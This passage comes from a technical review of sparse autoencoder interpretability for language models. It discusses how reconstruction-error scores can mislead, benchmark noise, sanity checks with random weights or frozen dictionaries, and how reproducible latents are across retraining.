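Registers almost eliminated the gap between total and content FVU, and redirecting fewer neurons had a weaker effect, as the dominance factor predicts. Total FVU alone would make the SAE seem more than 30 times worse on the model with registers, although its content error rose by less than a third.

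The test does not confirm the tiling result for vision models. Across the whole dictionary, 29% of latents recurred in the original model, compared with 14% to 16% when registers had removed the direction's dominance. Bypass also lowered the rate, to 17%, and improved content FVU only from 0.343 to 0.333. Delisle and Tan report no top-50 rates for these SAEs, so the most important latents could still have become more stable.

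Total scores can also move the other way when a model has registers. In *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026), SAEs for the smaller DINOv2-small explained the most variance, 81%, when trained on both patches and registers. Delisle and Tan trained their SAEs only on patches. If the registers have long activations, including them could raise the share of variance that is easy to reconstruct. A separate content FVU for the patches would show whether the SAE had improved.

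## What can reconstruction error tell us?

Each activation x is the sum of an SAE's reconstruction x̂ and the reconstruction error e:

x = x̂ + e

A plot of latents shows only what went into the reconstruction x̂. Anything the SAE missed is in the error e. If the SAE put something into x̂ that the activation lacks, e contains its opposite, and the two cancel when x̂ and e are added. Comparing the activation, x̂ and e can therefore help to locate the source of an irregular pattern. The usual error scores are much less informative because they reduce e to a single number.

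### A small error can do a lot of damage

FVU measures how much of the activation vector is missing from the reconstruction x̂. Splice cost is the increase in the model's prediction loss when x̂ replaces the activation on every token at one layer and the remaining blocks run as usual.

The size of a reconstruction error can differ greatly from its effect on the model's output. Suppose an activation has two independent parts, A with a variance of 99 and B with a variance of 1, and that later blocks ignore A and use B to choose between two possible next words.

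| What the SAE misses | FVU | Probability of the right word | Loss | Splice cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 90% | 0.11 | 0 |
| All of B | 1% | 50% | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| About a fifth of A | 20% | 90% | 0.11 | 0 |

For small errors, splicing in the reconstruction changes the loss on a token by approximately −g · e, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation. FVU counts squared error equally in every direction, whereas the change in loss depends on how much of the error lies along g.

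Something like the last row occurs in practice. End-to-end SAEs are trained to match the model's predictions instead of its activations. Lee and Heimersheim (2024) note in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* that these SAEs generally have large reconstruction errors but change the predictions little. The two measures agree better within one family of SAEs. When Gao and colleagues varied only the dictionary's width, splice cost followed normalised error along a smooth curve. At the same normalised error, though, TopK SAEs had a lower splice cost than other types.

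### Why "loss recovered" flatters

A splice cost of 0.5 is hard to judge by itself, so many papers report the share of the loss that the SAE recovers:

loss recovered = (L_zero − L_SAE) / (L_zero − L_original)

L_zero is the loss after the researcher sets the activation to zero on every token. Suppose the original loss is 2.0, the loss with the SAE is 2.5 and L_zero is 12.0. The SAE recovers 95% of the loss, even though perplexity has risen from 7.4 to 12.2. Zeroing the residual stream deletes everything the model has computed so far, so almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison.

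Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4, and it scored 98.2% on loss recovered. But when its reconstructions replaced the original activations, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. Gao and colleagues consider this comparison more natural than loss recovered, though it requires knowing how loss falls with compute in that family of models.

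The mean activation is a less extreme baseline, and *SharedSAE* (2026) uses it. If replacing every token's activation with the mean gave a loss of 7.0 in the example above, the same SAE would recover 90%. Zero is still a common baseline, and *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) uses it for its scores. Percentages computed with different baselines are not comparable.

Loss also doesn't measure how the model distributes probability among the wrong tokens. If the model gives the right token a probability of 40% before and after the splice but redistributes the other 60% completely, the loss doesn't change. KL divergence compares the whole distribution over next tokens, so it would detect the difference. *ScopeSAE* (2026) describes an SAE that lowers the model's prediction loss, although its normalised error is nearly twice that of a TopK SAE and its KL divergence is 4.5 times as high.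 The paper attributes this to the SAE removing parts of the activation that don't help prediction. That may be useful, but an SAE that improves a model's predictions has changed its behaviour, so it is questionable evidence of what the original model does.

Dividing KL divergence by a baseline, the divergence when activations are set to zero, can reverse a ranking. In *SAEBench* (2025), a widely used set of SAE tests, SAEs for a trained model had better KL scores than SAEs for a model with random weights, despite higher absolute KL divergence. A random model's predictions are close to meaningless, so there is little for a reconstruction to preserve. It is safest to report the original loss, the loss with the SAE and the baseline loss separately.

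### Explained variance of 96%, loss up by three quarters

*Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees*, a research log from February 2026, compares the measures in 36 TopK SAEs, which cover two Pythia models, three depths and six values of k from 8 to 256. Each SAE was trained on 10 million tokens. The table gives the results for the middle layer with k = 8. Explained variance is 1 − FVU.

| | Pythia-70M | Pythia-410M |
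|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 80.7% | 96.1% |
| Total variance per token | 227 | 4,131 |
| Squared error per token | 44 | 161 |
| Rise in prediction loss | 66.0% | 76.5% |

The larger model has almost four times the squared error but 18 times the variance, so its FVU looks much better. At all six values of k, its SAE explained more variance but raised the loss by a larger percentage. According to the log's figures, a single direction, PC1, holds roughly 92% of the variance in the larger model's middle layer. If the SAE rebuilds PC1 almost perfectly, its content FVU is about 50%.

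A measure that treats each token separately avoids some of this. The length of the error averaged 58% of the activation's length in the larger model and 51% in the smaller one, which agrees with the ranking by loss. Pooled and per-token scores differ most when a few tokens are very long. Suppose one token has a squared length of 9,000,000 and a squared error of 90,000, while another has 400 and 200. If we ignore the mean, the pooled error is 1% of the total, but the two tokens' errors are 1% and 50%, which average 25.5%. *SharedSAE* trains on the per-token score and reports the pooled one.

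The difference between the two models is much less certain than the difference between the measures. At k = 8, the 95% confidence intervals for the rise in loss overlap (53–83% and 62–95%). The SAEs were also undertrained. At k = 32, training on ten times as many tokens reduced the rise from 27% to 10% in the smaller model and from 29% to 8% in the larger one, which reversed their order. In the smaller model at k = 8, five times as much training halved the rise in loss to 33% but reduced FVU by less than a third, so FVU alone would have understated the improvement.

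### Computing the same statistic three times

To find out where a disputed pattern comes from, a researcher can measure it with a statistic computed separately on x, x̂ and e for the same tokens. The statistic could be the silhouette score for clusters or effective rank for collapse. For extreme values, a common choice is kurtosis, the average fourth power of deviations from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. Kurtosis is 3 for a normal distribution and much higher when rare values lie far from the rest.

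| In x | In x̂ | In e | What this suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | The pattern existed before the SAE, which preserved it |
| Yes | No | Yes | The SAE missed the pattern |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The SAE captured part of it, or a few extreme tokens dominate all three |
| Yes | No | No | The pattern is divided between x̂ and e and too weak to detect in either |
| No | Yes | Yes | The SAE introduced the pattern, and the error cancels it |
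| No | Yes | No | The SAE removed noise that hid the pattern, or cut a continuous range into groups |
| No | No | Yes | The SAE fails systematically on some tokens, or the pattern is too weak to show in x |

Researchers can detect cancellation between the reconstruction x̂ and the error e by comparing variances. Along any direction, the variance of the activation x equals the variance of x̂ plus the variance of e plus twice their covariance. If x has a variance of 1 in some direction while x̂ and e each have a variance of 4, the covariance must be −3.5. In that case, x̂ and e mostly cancel, and the large values in x̂ are not in the activation.

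An SAE can also create groups without leaving a matching pattern in the error. Suppose a quantity in the model varies evenly between 0 and 1, and the SAE reconstructs everything below 0.5 as 0.25 and everything above as 0.75. The reconstruction has two perfect clusters, but the activation has none, and the error is spread evenly between −0.25 and 0.25. The results would look the same if x contained two real clusters hidden by noise and the SAE had removed the noise. Telling these cases apart requires a linear probe or another method that doesn't use the SAE.

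Effective rank needs particular care because it doesn't add up the way vectors do. If x has equal spread in four directions and the SAE reconstructs only two of them, the effective ranks are 4 for x, 2 for x̂ and 2 for e. The reconstruction looks collapsed because the SAE left out half the directions, without any cancellation.

The size of the error matters as well as its shape. A quantity that is nonzero on one token in 1,000 has a kurtosis of about 1,000 whether its value there is 100 or 0.01, so each statistic should come with the vector's share of the variance. Tokens with extreme activations can also distort the comparison. If an SAE reconstructs an activation of length 3,000 with an error of 1%, the error has length 30, which is longer than an ordinary activation of length 20. The outlier then appears in all three vectors, even though the SAE reconstructed it well. Repeating the comparison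 without the longest activations shows how much of the pattern depends on them.

A more serious limitation is that the comparison tests x̂, whereas most plots show individual latents, and different sets of latents can produce the same x̂. With absorption or tiling, for example, x̂ can match x while the error contains nothing suspicious. A clean result therefore rules out a pattern that the SAE added to the reconstruction, but the SAE may still have divided the reconstruction among latents in a misleading way.

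Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) made a comparison of this kind in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*. They measured how accurately a linear function of x predicts a vector's squared length. The prediction should be accurate if the vector is a sum of nearly perpendicular features. Across 329 SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, it was almost perfect for x itself and less accurate for the error. The drop came mostly from one component of the error, which they then studied separately.

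### Is an SAE's error worse than a random one?

If the reconstruction error were harmless noise, replacing x with x̂ should do no more damage than moving x the same distance in a random direction. Wes Gurnee reported in 2024 that in GPT-2 Small's residual stream, the replacement did 2.2 to 4.5 times as much damage, measured by KL divergence, and he called SAE errors "pathological". This suggested that SAEs systematically lose something the model needs.

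Lee and Heimersheim argue that the random direction was an unfair comparison. Real activations vary far more in some directions than in others, whereas Gurnee's random errors had no preferred direction. Suppose activations in a 768-dimensional space vary along only 77 directions, and later blocks respond only to those. A random error of length 10 has about a tenth of its squared length in those directions, so its length there is about 3.2, compared with 10 for an equally long error made of real activation content.

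Lee and Heimersheim tried two more realistic baselines on about 2 million tokens. One used the difference between two real activations from other tokens, and the other used the difference between two artificial vectors drawn from a normal distribution with the same covariance as the activations. Neither included the activation being replaced, because subtracting part of it has a large effect by itself. Both baselines generally caused about as much damage as the SAE error. At layer 6, the match was close for SAEs with a range of L0 values, but the results varied considerably between layers, which they do not explain.

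The better baselines remove the main reason for thinking that SAE errors are unusually harmful, at least in GPT-2 Small. The errors still do about as much damage as changes of the same size in the directions that real activations occupy. We would expect this if the errors contained ordinary content that the SAE had failed to capture.

A later post, *What is the functional role of SAE errors*, tested the error's role in Gemma-2 2B on sentences where the verb must agree with a subject several words earlier. Removing the errors from the parts of the model that handle this task destroyed its performance, and restoring a small group of latents somewhat past the middle of the model repaired it completely. The post suggests that the errors contain intermediate results from which later layers compute those latents. Another explanation, also consistent with the repair, is that the later layers' computation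 fails because activations without their errors are unlike any those layers encountered in training. According to the post, newer kinds of SAE have improved the latents but made no progress on the error, part of which might be irreducible.

*Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) tests whether an SAE's latents predict behaviour more reliably when its reconstruction error (FVU) is lower. It compares six SAEs at one point in Gemma-3 1B, testing how well the separate effects of latents predict their combined effect. Across three tasks, FVU correlated with two measures of prediction failure at between −0.11 and 0.03, while a measure designed for the purpose correlated at 0.20 to 0.43. The test covers only one location, but its results don't support using FVU to choose between those SAEs.

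### Much of the error is predictable

Engels and colleagues call the variance that SAEs fail to explain "dark matter". To find out what it consists of, they fitted a linear map from x to the error vector e on 150,000 tokens and tested it on another 97,000. The map explained 15% to 72% of the variance in e, depending on the SAE. A linear prediction of the error's squared length explained 70% to 95% of its variance.

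Some predictability is unsurprising. If an SAE has no latent for a feature, the error contains that feature's entire contribution, which a linear map can read from x. Shrinkage would also make the error linear in x. If every reconstruction were 0.9x, the error would be 0.1x. Reconstructions in this experiment were about 10% too short, but the predicted error had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 with x, whereas pure shrinkage would give 1.

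In the middle layers of Gemma 2, widening the dictionaries at a fixed L0 shrank the linear part of the error but left the remaining, nonlinear part about the same size. This fits the idea that wider SAEs gradually learn features that were missing, but that some of the error has another source. Gao and colleagues had found similar signs of a limit, because their curves of error against SAE size fitted better with a constant term that does not shrink as SAEs grow. They suggested unstructured noise in the activations as one possible reason.

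Engels and colleagues then trained a new SAE on each part of the error from one Gemma 2 9B dictionary, where the two parts were about the same size. The SAE for the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its latents scored about five percentage points lower on a test of their descriptions. Both differences suggest that the nonlinear part contains fewer unlearned features, but they are modest. Adding either part back to the reconstruction reduced the increase in the model's loss from splicing roughly in proportion to the part's size, so the nonlinear error also affects the model's predictions.

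Searching for a better combination of latents on each token, with the same dictionary and number of active latents (L0), cut the total fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) by 3% to 5% but left the nonlinear error almost unchanged. Outputs from SAEs on the preceding attention, MLP and residual activations predicted another 4% to 14% of the nonlinear error, so some of this error has structure that a single-layer SAE doesn't capture.

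For a disputed plot, a large linear error means the SAE may have missed features in x. It doesn't show that every pattern in e comes from the model, because a linear map can predict an SAE's regular mistakes as well as its omissions. The results exclude the first 200 tokens of every text, which earlier work had found easier to reconstruct, so they don't cover massive activations on the first token.

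### High scores without sparse features

Explained variance is weak evidence that activations are made of sparse features, because a method that doesn't assume such features can also score well. K-means clustering, for example, divides activations into groups and replaces each activation with its group's average. This is like an SAE that uses exactly one latent per token at a fixed strength.

In an informal experiment on two middle layers of Pythia-70M, k-means with about 4,000 or 16,000 clusters explained 72% to 87% of the variance. Simple SAEs did about as well, and better SAEs often explained more than 90%. Other researchers noticed that the first results used a different formula for explained variance. The experimenter corrected the results and concluded that they were evidence neither for nor against SAEs. In a rough check on GPT-2, another researcher got about 87% with k-means and 95%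 with an SAE that had 32 active latents.

High scores don't require real clusters either. Suppose points are spread evenly through a 14-dimensional cube, and each side is cut in half to make 2¹⁴ = 16,384 cells. Replacing every point with the centre of its cell explains 75% of the variance, because halving a range reduces its variance to a quarter. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per token can reconstruct everything perfectly without revealing any structure.

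An SAE's explained variance is therefore not very informative unless it exceeds that of k-means with the same number of dictionary entries. Even then, the SAE has the advantage of using more active latents per token. Where a few extreme tokens contribute most of the variance, the comparison should also use content FVU, since a handful of clusters could account for those tokens.

### What the remaining blocks do with an error

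When an error is spliced in at an early layer, all later blocks read x̂ instead of x. They therefore add different vectors to the residual stream, which may amplify the error or correct it, and attention can carry the error to other tokens. An error spliced in after the last block affects the output without passing through any further blocks.

Some evidence suggests that models can correct errors in their activations. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) cites work by Janiak and colleagues that found stable regions, in which small changes to an activation hardly affect the output. They suggest that these regions help the model correct errors. Whether an SAE's reconstruction stays within such a region depends on the error's size and direction.

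*Where Should Diffusion Enter a Language Model?* (2026) measured amplification directly, though with a diffusion-based network instead of an SAE. The network reconstructed activations at layer 3 of Llama-3.1-8B, and the resulting deviation grew gradually to about 1.44 times its original size by the final block. Inserting only a quarter of the error changed the model's most likely next token in 27% of cases and produced a KL divergence of 0.21, compared with 0.73 for the full error. The divergence was nearly proportional to the size of the inserted error, so the later blocks did not absorb even the smaller error.

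A 0.2 increase in loss from splicing in a reconstruction can therefore mean different things at different depths. At layer 4, it could come from a small error that later blocks amplified. At the final block, it has to come from an error that directly changes token scores or the final normalisation. A large error there can also barely raise the loss if it lies in directions that have little effect on the unembedding's output. The type of activation matters too, because replacing the residual stream replaces the sum of everything computed so far, while replacing one attention output changes only one term in that sum.

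In the Pythia sweep in *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees*, explained variance and preserved predictions moved in the same direction between the late layers of Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, but in opposite directions between their middle layers. However, the late layer was the final block in Pythia-70M, while three blocks followed it in Pythia-410M. Many latents in the smaller model's late SAEs were also dead, probably from too little training. The paper treats the late-layer result as confounded, so it can't show that FVU becomes trustworthy near the output.

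A fairer comparison would measure, at each layer, the damage from an SAE's error and the damage from an equally long difference between two real activations. Dividing the first by the second cancels much of the effect of depth. It is also unsafe to assume that findings about errors in middle layers hold in late layers. Engels and colleagues found that the squared length of the error was highly predictable from x through most of the model, but that predictability dropped steeply in the last few layers.

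### How far can the benchmarks be trusted?

If reconstruction scores are incomplete, researchers might turn to tests of the latents themselves. Chanin (2026) checked six such tests from *SAEBench* in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* He ran each test five times on the same published SAE, changing only the random seed, and calculated how large a difference between two single runs must be to be reliable at the 95% level. Sparse probing classifies texts using a few latents, and sae-probes is a version of it with 113 datasets instead of five.

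| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Automated descriptions | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 |

The last two tests remove latents and measure the effect on a classifier. Spurious correlation removal checks whether this corrects a deliberately biased classifier, and targeted probe perturbation checks whether it damages one classifier without harming related ones. In targeted probe perturbation, a single comparison between two SAEs is informative only if their scores differ by almost as much as the average score. With 500 latents removed, scores on both tests fell as SAEs trained for longer, which would imply that training makes an SAE worse. On artificial data with known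 features, spurious correlation removal ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of 35 trained SAEs. Chanin advises against using either test.

The other tests are steadier but still often fail to distinguish similar SAEs. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE from three random starts each. Only seven of 34 scores showed differences between the variants that were clearly greater than chance, and four of those seven were basic reconstruction measures. On several tests, a different variant scored best in each of the three starts. The rankings from different tests were also nearly unrelated, with an average correlation of 0.08, compared with 0.44 for a group of SAEs that differed more.

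Mean squared error separated SAEs more clearly than any other measure, but this precision doesn't make it a good measure of whether the latents match the model's features. A researcher who claims that a repair has improved an SAE should therefore show the improvement over several training runs and on more than one kind of test. Chanin's training experiments used only a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, so the noise and the rankings would need rechecking in layers near the output.

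## Does the pattern survive random models, random dictionaries and retraining?

Scores and plots are easier to judge beside a control that lacks one possible cause of the result. Randomizing a model's weights removes everything the model learned, and fixing part of an SAE at random values removes some of what the SAE learned. Retraining the SAE from a new random start tests whether the result depends on the accidents of a single run.

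If a pattern also appears in a random model, the model's training isn't needed to explain it, and if it appears with a random dictionary, the SAE's training isn't either. A pattern that returns after retraining could come from the model or from sparse coding.

### Language models with random weights

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* covers Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The researchers trained TopK SAEs with k = 32 on the residual stream of each trained model and four altered versions of it.

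| Version | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Step 0 | All weights return to their values before training | Architecture and text |
| Random weights and embeddings | Gaussian noise replaces every weight matrix | Mean and variance of each matrix |
| Random weights, trained embeddings | Gaussian noise replaces the matrices between the embedding and unembedding | Also the embedding and unembedding |
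| Noise input | Fresh Gaussian noise replaces a token's starting vector each time it occurs | The trained weights |

A word such as "small" still has the same starting vector wherever it occurs, unless the input is noise. In that case, any description of a latent should fail because even that regularity is gone.

A language model described each latent, then used the description to judge which marked tokens in a set of texts were marked correctly. In Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped across the layers, while noise input scored close to chance. Explained variance was also much closer between the trained and random versions than between either and noise input. In the smallest model, the random versions scored lower than the trained one, and the gap narrowed as models grew. This fits an earlier result from Bricken and colleagues, whose description scores separated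 a trained one-layer model from a random one.

Some trends that look like late-layer effects also appeared in models with random weights. In the three smallest models, description scores fell with depth in both the trained and random versions. A decline in these scores towards the output therefore needn't reflect anything the model learned.

The same may be true of large latent activations. In the fully randomised Pythia-6.9B, which has 32 blocks, the strongest activations of three example latents are 3.4 at layer 0, 22 at layer 4 and 80 at layer 20. This shows that a large value can occur deep in a network without training, but three latents can't establish a trend. In the version with trained embeddings, the examples rise from 46 at layer 12 to 130 at layer 24, then drop to 58 at layer 28.

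### The measure that separated trained from random

The researchers expected latents from random models to be simpler, so they measured how many different tokens each latent responds to. They added up a latent's activation on each token across its strongest examples and calculated the entropy of the resulting distribution over tokens. A latent that responds only to the token "small" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits.

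Entropy rose with depth in trained models but not in random ones, where it was generally lower. Even deep in a random network, most latents therefore responded to only one or a few tokens. For example, one latent at layer 20 of a random Pythia-6.9B fired on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving" and "Tony Stark", but the language model described it as responding to nouns for people or entities with authority over something.

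Noise input produced the highest entropy of all, so high entropy alone doesn't indicate learning. The trained models differed in having some latents with both high entropy and good descriptions. In the random models, a latent that responded to more tokens usually had a worse description. In a late-layer plot, groups of latents that each respond to a single word are therefore weak evidence of learned structure, and latents that respond predictably to many different words are better evidence.

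### Why random models give readable latents

Text is already sparse, since any one word or topic is absent from most of it. A random network may simply pass this structure on. Suppose an activation is a sum of a few features plus noise, x = Dz + noise, where z is mostly zero. A weight matrix W turns it into

Wx = (WD)z + W × noise

The directions have changed from D to WD, but the sparse list z is the same, and an SAE can still find it.

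Random networks also seem to add sparsity. The researchers made artificial data from 512 features in 256 dimensions and compared it with Gaussian noise of the same mean and standard deviation. At the same reconstruction quality, SAEs could encode the artificial data with much sparser latents than the noise. Most of this difference disappeared after both datasets passed through a random two-layer MLP. Similarly, in a smaller experiment, the random MLP made both word vectors and their Gaussian counterparts easier to encode sparsely. The paper leaves open which effect matters more in a random transformer.

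A pattern that survives random weights may therefore reflect which words occur in the text rather than an artefact of the SAE. Artefacts may also disappear when the weights are random, so a pattern's disappearance doesn't show that the model represents it. For example, massive activations are absent from Pythia models before training, so the dominance of PC1 that they cause should be absent too. The groups of cancelling latents that TopK SAEs use to rebuild PC1 should then disappear as well, even though they are a fault in the SAE.

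The choice of random model also matters. Results from the re-randomised models were closer to the trained model's than results from step 0 were. The researchers think this may be because re-randomising preserves the scale of each weight matrix. A comparison of activation sizes needs models with matching weight scales, or it will mostly measure the difference in scale.

### Dictionaries frozen at random values

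Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model alone and restricted the SAE. They trained three baselines beside each ordinary SAE:

- The frozen decoder keeps every decoder direction at its random starting value, while the encoder learns when each latent should fire.
- The frozen encoder keeps the encoder directions random, and the SAE learns only the firing thresholds and the decoder.
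- The soft-frozen decoder lets decoder directions move, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. Training pulls back any direction that crosses this limit.

The main experiment used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 latents and 500 million training tokens. Frozen SAEs nearly matched ordinary ones, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for automated descriptions, 0.69 against 0.72 for classifying texts with one latent, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts. The editing test moves latent values from one word to another, such as from "Tokyo" to "Paris", so that the model places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there. Its score is the average of how often the target fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same.

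The headline figures take the best baseline for each test, which makes the frozen SAEs look more uniformly good than they are. These are the scores for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160:

| SAE | Explained variance | Classifying, 1 latent | Classifying, 5 latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
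| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

No frozen SAE comes close to the fully trained SAE on every measure. Korznikov and colleagues made 30 comparisons per measure across all their layers and models, with three training runs each. The fully trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 for explained variance, in 21 for classifying with one latent and in 20 for editing. With so few runs, the remaining 19 comparisons for classification and editing are weak evidence that the SAEs are equally good.

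High description scores in the two versions that restrict the decoder don't mean that random latents are readable. The descriptions cover when a latent fires, which depends on the encoder, and the encoder learns freely in both versions. Freezing the encoder tests readability directly, and only about 30% of the latents in that BatchTopK SAE scored above 0.7. That is still a notable share for random directions. Similarly, in the BERT experiment, top-ten lists for random directions looked as meaningful as those for neurons.

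### The one late layer in the test

Korznikov and colleagues also tested layer 19 of Gemma's 26, in the last third of the model. The trained BatchTopK SAE outperformed the best frozen version there, scoring 0.806 against 0.758 on classification with one latent and 0.900 against 0.829 with five.

The editing scores at layer 19 all lie between 0.49 and 0.52, including those for SAEs with a random encoder. An edit that changed nothing would also score about 0.5, because it would fail on every target fact and preserve every other one, so similar scores don't show that the SAEs edit equally well. In Llama-3-8B, one frozen SAE that had accidentally failed, explaining none of the variance and classifying texts at chance, still scored 0.485 for editing, compared with 0.527 for the trained version. The editing test doesn't seem to distinguish between SAEs at these two layers.

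These experiments compare scores, so a researcher with a disputed plot would have to redraw it using a frozen encoder. Some patterns should survive easily, such as a few activation vectors with very large norms topping many latents' lists of top examples. If a cluster of latents disappears when the encoder is frozen, it depends on something the encoder learned, whether or not the model uses it.

### Does a cosine of 0.8 leave room to learn?

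*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* seems to have no published outside reply so far. An obvious objection is that latents in the soft-frozen decoder could still learn a given feature. Korznikov and colleagues argue that they can't, because a latent's random starting direction would need a cosine of at least 0.8 with the feature. In 2,304 dimensions, the chance that any of the 73,728 latents starts that close is below 1 in 10³¹⁵.

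That calculation rules out perfect alignment, but a latent can be useful without it. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its start r can still put a component of 0.6 along any feature f at right angles to r:

d = 0.8r + 0.6f

The latent's cosine with f is 0.6, whereas the best of 73,728 random directions would reach only about 0.09. Alone, it leaves at least 64% of f's squared length unexplained. Ten such latents with unrelated starting directions, firing together, can reduce that to 15%, because their random parts largely average out. An SAE with an L0 of 160 has enough latents active at once to include such groups.

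Scores at several limits show how much the movement matters. All the SAEs here started from uniformly random directions, whereas the frozen decoder's directions above followed the covariance of the activations, so its scores there differ from those here.

| Lowest cosine allowed | Largest new component | Explained variance | Classifying, 1 latent | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (frozen) | 0 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |
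| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| No limit | 1 | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |

A limit of 0.95 closes 62% of the gap in explained variance between the frozen and the unrestricted decoder, and a limit of 0.8 closes 84%. Editing also improves once the directions can move. The soft-frozen SAE could therefore still learn a lot, and its results are better evidence of how much small changes in direction can help than of how good random directions are.

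By contrast, movement within the limit did not help classification with one latent. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that a dictionary with tens of thousands of latents will contain some that match almost any concept by chance, and their criticism is most convincing for this test.

They also anticipate the objection that meaning may lie in groups of latents, and point out that with five latents the best frozen SAE trails the trained one by only 3% to 8%. But at layer 12, the soft-frozen SAE trails by 15%.

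### How many known features does an SAE recover?

Artificial data has known features, so researchers can check whether an SAE recovers them. Korznikov and colleagues placed 3,200 features at random in 100 dimensions, with 20 present on average, and gave each SAE 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20. When all features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. In the BatchTopK SAE, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine above 0.8. A TopK SAE, however, recovered 99.9% of the features.

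In a more realistic version, some features occurred about 20,000 times as often as others. All four types explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent.

These percentages count every feature equally, however rare. Under the distribution used, the most frequent 7–9% of features account for 50–59% of all occurrences, and the most frequent 43% account for almost 99%. If the SAEs found the most frequent features, the TopK SAE missed little that occurs often. The other three still missed a great deal, which was not apparent from their explained variance.

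The setting is also crowded, with 20 random directions active in 100 dimensions. An absent feature therefore picks up an accidental response with a standard deviation of about 0.45, and around 20 of the 3,180 absent features would respond above 1.1. A feature that is present responds at about 1, so projection alone can't identify which features are present. Gemma has the same ratio of latents to dimensions in these experiments, but 160 random directions in 2,304 dimensions would interfere less, with a standard deviation of about 0.26. Crowding can't be the whole explanation, though, because the TopK SAE succeeded under the same conditions.

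TopK also recovered features best on a separate artificial benchmark with correlated features. On Gemma it had no advantage, and its frozen versions stayed as competitive as those of the other types. So the ranking of sparsity rules on artificial data may not hold for language models.

### Training the SAE again

Paulo and Belrose used a strict rule to decide whether a latent recurs. They paired the latents of two SAEs one to one to maximise the average cosine similarity, once for the encoders and once for the decoders. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both cosines were at least 0.7. They found that 30% of latents were shared in Llama 3 8B, and 42% in an MLP layer of Pythia-160M after training the SAEs on 8 billion tokens.

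Even with nine SAEs for the Pythia layer, about 35% of the latents in any one of them had no partner in the other eight. If every latent had the same 58% chance of lacking a partner in each of the other SAEs, only about 1% would lack one in all eight. Some latents must therefore be much less likely to recur than others.

A latent can be easy to describe even if it appears in only one of two SAEs. One such latent responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.865, but its closest match in the second SAE had a cosine similarity of only 0.10. An interpretable latent in a late-layer plot may therefore not reappear when the SAE is retrained.

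The proportion of shared latents fell with wider dictionaries and larger k, rose with longer training, and was higher in L1 SAEs than in TopK SAEs even at the same sparsity. It was almost constant through the middle layers and lower in the early layers and the last one. The lower rate in the last layer may be compatible with Delisle and Tan's finding that 96% of the top 50 latents recurred in the final block of Pythia-1.4B. They studied a different model and activation, and counted only the latents that mattered most to the model's predictions. Those latents are often the least reproducible in middle layers, but near the output they may recur reliably while much of the remaining dictionary does not.

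### Different latents in the same subspace

Gerasimov and colleagues compared one TopK SAE for layer 7 of GPT-2 with 95 others and recorded how often each latent had a match, defined as a decoder cosine of at least 0.7. The average was about 75%, but most latents recurred in either almost every run or almost none, and the first group was larger. They called a latent stable if it recurred in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it recurred in at most 5%.

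Unstable latents fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and responded more often to spelling and punctuation. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the automated descriptions of unstable latents and 11% of those for stable latents, while "phrase" appeared in 4% of the descriptions of unstable latents and 32% of those for stable ones.

The unstable latents were concentrated in fewer dimensions than the stable ones, with an effective rank of 59% to 65% of the available dimensions, compared with about 80% for stable latents. A classifier trained to recognise unstable latents from their decoder directions in one SAE worked about as well on another, and the main directions of the unstable group in one run also captured most of the group in a different run. Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that each run divides the same region of the activation space differently.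 They reproduced this on artificial data with features confined to a few dimensions, where SAEs found the right subspace but not the individual features.

When the latents in a cluster don't recur after retraining, a researcher should still check whether the subspace they span recurs. Suppose a cluster in GPT-2 spans 50 of the 768 dimensions. A random direction would have 6.5% of its squared length in that subspace on average. If the latent directions in the corresponding cluster from a second run average 60%, much of the subspace is reproducible even though its division into latents changes.

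In a further experiment, Gerasimov and colleagues built new SAEs from the latents that recurred most often. After brief training, these SAEs reconstructed activations nearly as well as ordinary SAEs, but further training made some of the latents less likely to recur. This would be odd if only stable directions helped reconstruction, which suggests that unstable latents are useful too.

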